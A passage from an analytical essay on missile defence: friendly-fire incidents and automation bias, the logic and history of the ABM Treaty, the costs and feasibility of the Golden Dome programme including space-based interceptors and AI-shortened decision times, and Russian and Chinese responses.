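| Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020 (176 dead) | An Iranian crew had not realigned its radar after moving, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction |

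The crews in 2003 showed something close to automation bias, while the crew in 1988 trusted its machine too little. Machine learning might have helped in 2020, since a program could have matched the radar track against the airport's departures. The Iranian crew also could not reach its command post before firing. Iran had left its airspace open although it expected an American attack, and closing it would have been a more reliable safeguard than any classifier.

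Defences made the same kind of mistake in 2026. Late on 1 March, American time, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the jets as friendly-fire losses. On 4 December a US F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). There is no public evidence that AI played a part in either incident.

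More automation would help against saturation attacks, because people can't assess hundreds of targets in a few minutes. But attacks that large also fill the sky with friendly jets and interceptors, which creates more chances for error. A partial solution is to let the software fire by itself only at objects that move like ballistic missiles, and to require a person's approval for anything that flies like an aircraft. Even this rule can fail if the software misclassifies a jet as a ballistic missile, as the Patriot losses show.

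### A shield over a whole country

A defence that stops 90% of conventional missiles can keep a city working through a war. Against nuclear weapons, 90% is far too low, because one warhead can destroy the centre of a city. The table assumes that only 4% of warheads get through, as in the two-layer example, and that whether one gets through is independent of the others.

| Warheads that arrive | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one does |
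|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | Practically certain |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |
| 30 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 34% |

This shield seems almost useless against a full attack by a state with 1,000 warheads, which could still destroy 40 targets. But if the country with the shield strikes first and only 10 of those warheads survive, there is only about a one-in-three chance that any would get through. Its rival has to plan for that situation, and may build more missiles or prepare to launch on warning, even if the country with the shield has no intention of attacking.

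Such a strike would still be a terrible gamble, because one decoy that fooled the sensors could let all ten warheads through. But the rival cannot be sure the other side's leaders would recognize the risk.

This was the reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin objected that defence was moral and attack was not. The Soviet government later accepted that each side's defences would push the other to build more missiles. The treaty banned defences based at sea, in the air or in space, and allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. The two countries cut the limit to one site in 1974. The Soviet Union kept interceptors around Moscow, while the United States closed its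 only site, in North Dakota, in 1976.

Critics disliked the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it deliberately left whole populations undefended. It also failed to stop the arms race, as the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads to their missiles for years. And it did nothing about countries outside the treaty, such as North Korea. President George W. Bush gave this gap as his main reason for leaving the treaty in 2002.

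The United States then built a small national defence, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Russia still signed New START in 2010, so the end of the ABM Treaty did not immediately make arms control impossible. But it did affect Russian weapons later. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new systems as a response to American missile defence, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone with a large nuclear warhead. A missile shield could not stop the drone, Poseidon, which according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* could in theory wait near the American coast for years.

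### The case for and against Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence of the United States, now called Golden Dome, against missile attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. In September 2026 the official in charge, General Michael Guetlein, described a much smaller first goal. He said the priority was to stop "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders.

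Supporters at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, use limited attacks of this kind to argue for Golden Dome. Lamb and Grego (2026) oppose the programme but list the council's examples in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

| Limited attack | Size |
|---|---|
| One missile that Russia, China or North Korea launches by accident | 5 to 10 warheads |
| A Russian or Chinese strike to force concessions | 12 missiles, 60 warheads |
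| A Russian submarine that fires without orders | 16 missiles, about 100 warheads |
| Everything North Korea may soon be able to launch | 20 missiles, each with several warheads |

Shooting down an accidentally launched missile might prevent both the deaths and the retaliation. Protecting leaders could also be stabilising, because a president who expects to survive the first minutes of an attack has less need to order retaliation on an uncertain warning.

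An accidental launch can look almost the same to a missile defence system as retaliation with the weapons that survive a first strike, because each might involve about 10 warheads. A system that could stop the accidental launch would also make a rival worry that its own second strike could be stopped, and no change to the software would limit the system to accidents.

Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and Grego, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubt that even the limited goals are achievable. In an earlier assessment, *Golden Dome* (2025), they estimated that the United States had spent almost $500 billion on ballistic missile defence over 70 years. They found that no system had yet proved able to intercept a single warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. They add that limited attackers could use sophisticated countermeasures too.

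The most disputed part of the plan is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which would hit a missile while its motor was still burning, before it could release warheads and decoys. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calculated in May 2026 that keeping two interceptors in reach for each of 10 missiles would take 7,800 satellites, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. The fleet would have to be this large because interceptors would have only three to five minutes to reach a missile, so they would have to orbit close to the earth, where each is near any one launch site only briefly. Air resistance would bring each satellite down after about five years, so 20 years of cover would take roughly 30,000.

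The fleet would cost $743 billion and could engage 10 missiles at once, which works out to about $74 billion per missile. To launch 20 missiles together instead of 10, an enemy would need to build only 10 more. Cheaper rockets, which supporters hope will change this, would save little because CBO had already assumed a very low launch price, and launches made up less than 5% of the total.

AI could improve these numbers somewhat by saving time. Suppose a missile's motor burns for 240 seconds and the defence takes 60 seconds to detect it, classify it and decide to fire. An interceptor then has 180 seconds to reach the missile. If software cut the delay to 30 seconds, the interceptor could fly about 17% farther and cover 36% more area, so the fleet could shrink by roughly a quarter. This rough estimate ignores the time an interceptor takes to accelerate.

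A defence that has to decide within 30 seconds leaves no time for human judgement. Rockets carrying satellites also produce a bright exhaust plume, so the system might mistake a Chinese space launch for a missile attack and shoot it down. That error could start a war between nuclear powers.

CBO estimated that a complete system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Without the space interceptors, it would cost $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). The article quotes Guetlein as saying the interceptors will not go into production unless they are affordable. He puts the programme's cost at $185 billion over 10 years and says outsiders misunderstand its design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on that design.

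By autumn 2026 the Pentagon had awarded contracts for Golden Dome, but there was little public evidence of how well it worked. Twelve companies had passed ground tests for space interceptors, and the first flight tests are due in 2027. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the command and control system "passed with flying colors" in several tests, though the Pentagon has released few details. The Pentagon wants a first working version of Golden Dome by summer 2028 and the full system in 2035.

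Funding is less certain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but the Pentagon requested most of the next year's money through a one-off bill. Senate appropriators objected to that method in November and also want an independent cost estimate. The White House has asked Congress to let it spend $5 billion more in the meantime, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026).

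### How Russia and China respond

In May 2025 Russia and China jointly condemned the project as deeply destabilising. They may not need to change their forces much to defeat it. CBO concluded that either country might overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system by firing many missiles at once. It added that they might still enlarge their arsenals to be sure of keeping that ability, and that countries such as North Korea could build more missiles or better decoys. Grego expects a race between attack and defence in which the defence is costly and ineffective.

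American officials reply that the competition has already begun. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the US Space Force, said adversaries had put interceptors in space. A spokesperson later said he meant missiles fired at satellites from the ground or the air, and a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm. Those weapons threaten American satellites, but they do not defend China against nuclear missiles. China's new silo fields are harder to interpret, because Beijing began building them before Trump announced Golden Dome, and fear of a first strike would explain them at least as well as fear of a missile shield.

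A new version of the ABM Treaty would be harder to verify than the old one. The 1972 treaty limited launchers and large radars, which take years to build and are visible to satellites. In 1983 American satellites detected a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. A software update that made interceptors better at rejecting decoys could strengthen a defence overnight without changing anything visible to satellites.
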